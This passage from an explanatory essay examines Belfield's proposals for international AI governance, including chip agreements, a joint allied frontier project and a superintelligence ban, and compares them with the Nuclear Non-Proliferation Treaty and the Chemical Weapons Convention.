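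But the incentive is weakest for China, the country that matters most, because it makes its own AI chips and every restriction gives it another reason to improve them. Better training methods would also make secret training runs harder to notice.

Belfield's last proposal is for the United States and its allies to train frontier models together, in partnership with companies. He thinks this would be safer and more legitimate than leaving it to large companies or a single country. It would reduce the race among the members and might put fewer dangerous models at risk of theft. But it would also create the most powerful AI developer in the world, and countries outside it might respond by starting their own projects. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the final stage, by which time they may have less reason to trust the project.

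He expects all this to take years or decades. Official talks between the United States and China are at an early stage. The two governments held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was useful, but it did not require either side to let inspectors into a data centre. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation based in Shanghai, so the two countries may also disagree about which institution should be in charge.

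### Permitted and forbidden countries

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, one of Belfield's models, recognises five nuclear powers, the countries that had tested a weapon before 1967. Every other country that joins promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the five promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but they still have their weapons. India never signed, and in 1998 Jaswant Singh, soon to be its foreign minister, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid".

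The treaty has still done a lot of good, which shows that an unfair agreement can make everyone safer, including the countries it treats unfairly. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. Inspections and a shared rule against new nuclear powers made it harder for other countries to get these weapons, though American protection of allies and the expense of building a bomb also helped.

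An AI treaty could avoid the worst of the problem by basing permission on conduct. Under Belfield's chip agreement, any country could qualify by regulating its developers properly, whereas the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't allow any country to qualify as a sixth nuclear power. But those who wrote the standard could make it hard for newcomers to meet, as American airlines and dentists did. And a poor country with no frontier developer would gain little from the right to license one, unless the promise to share AI's benefits was more reliable than the nuclear powers' promise to disarm.

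A ban on superintelligence has an advantage over licensing because it could apply to every country equally, so no country would have to accept a rival's right to build what it could not. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, forbids chemical weapons to all its members, and the United States finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2023. Fairness would still be a problem for models just below the ban, because the companies able to train them are in only a few countries.
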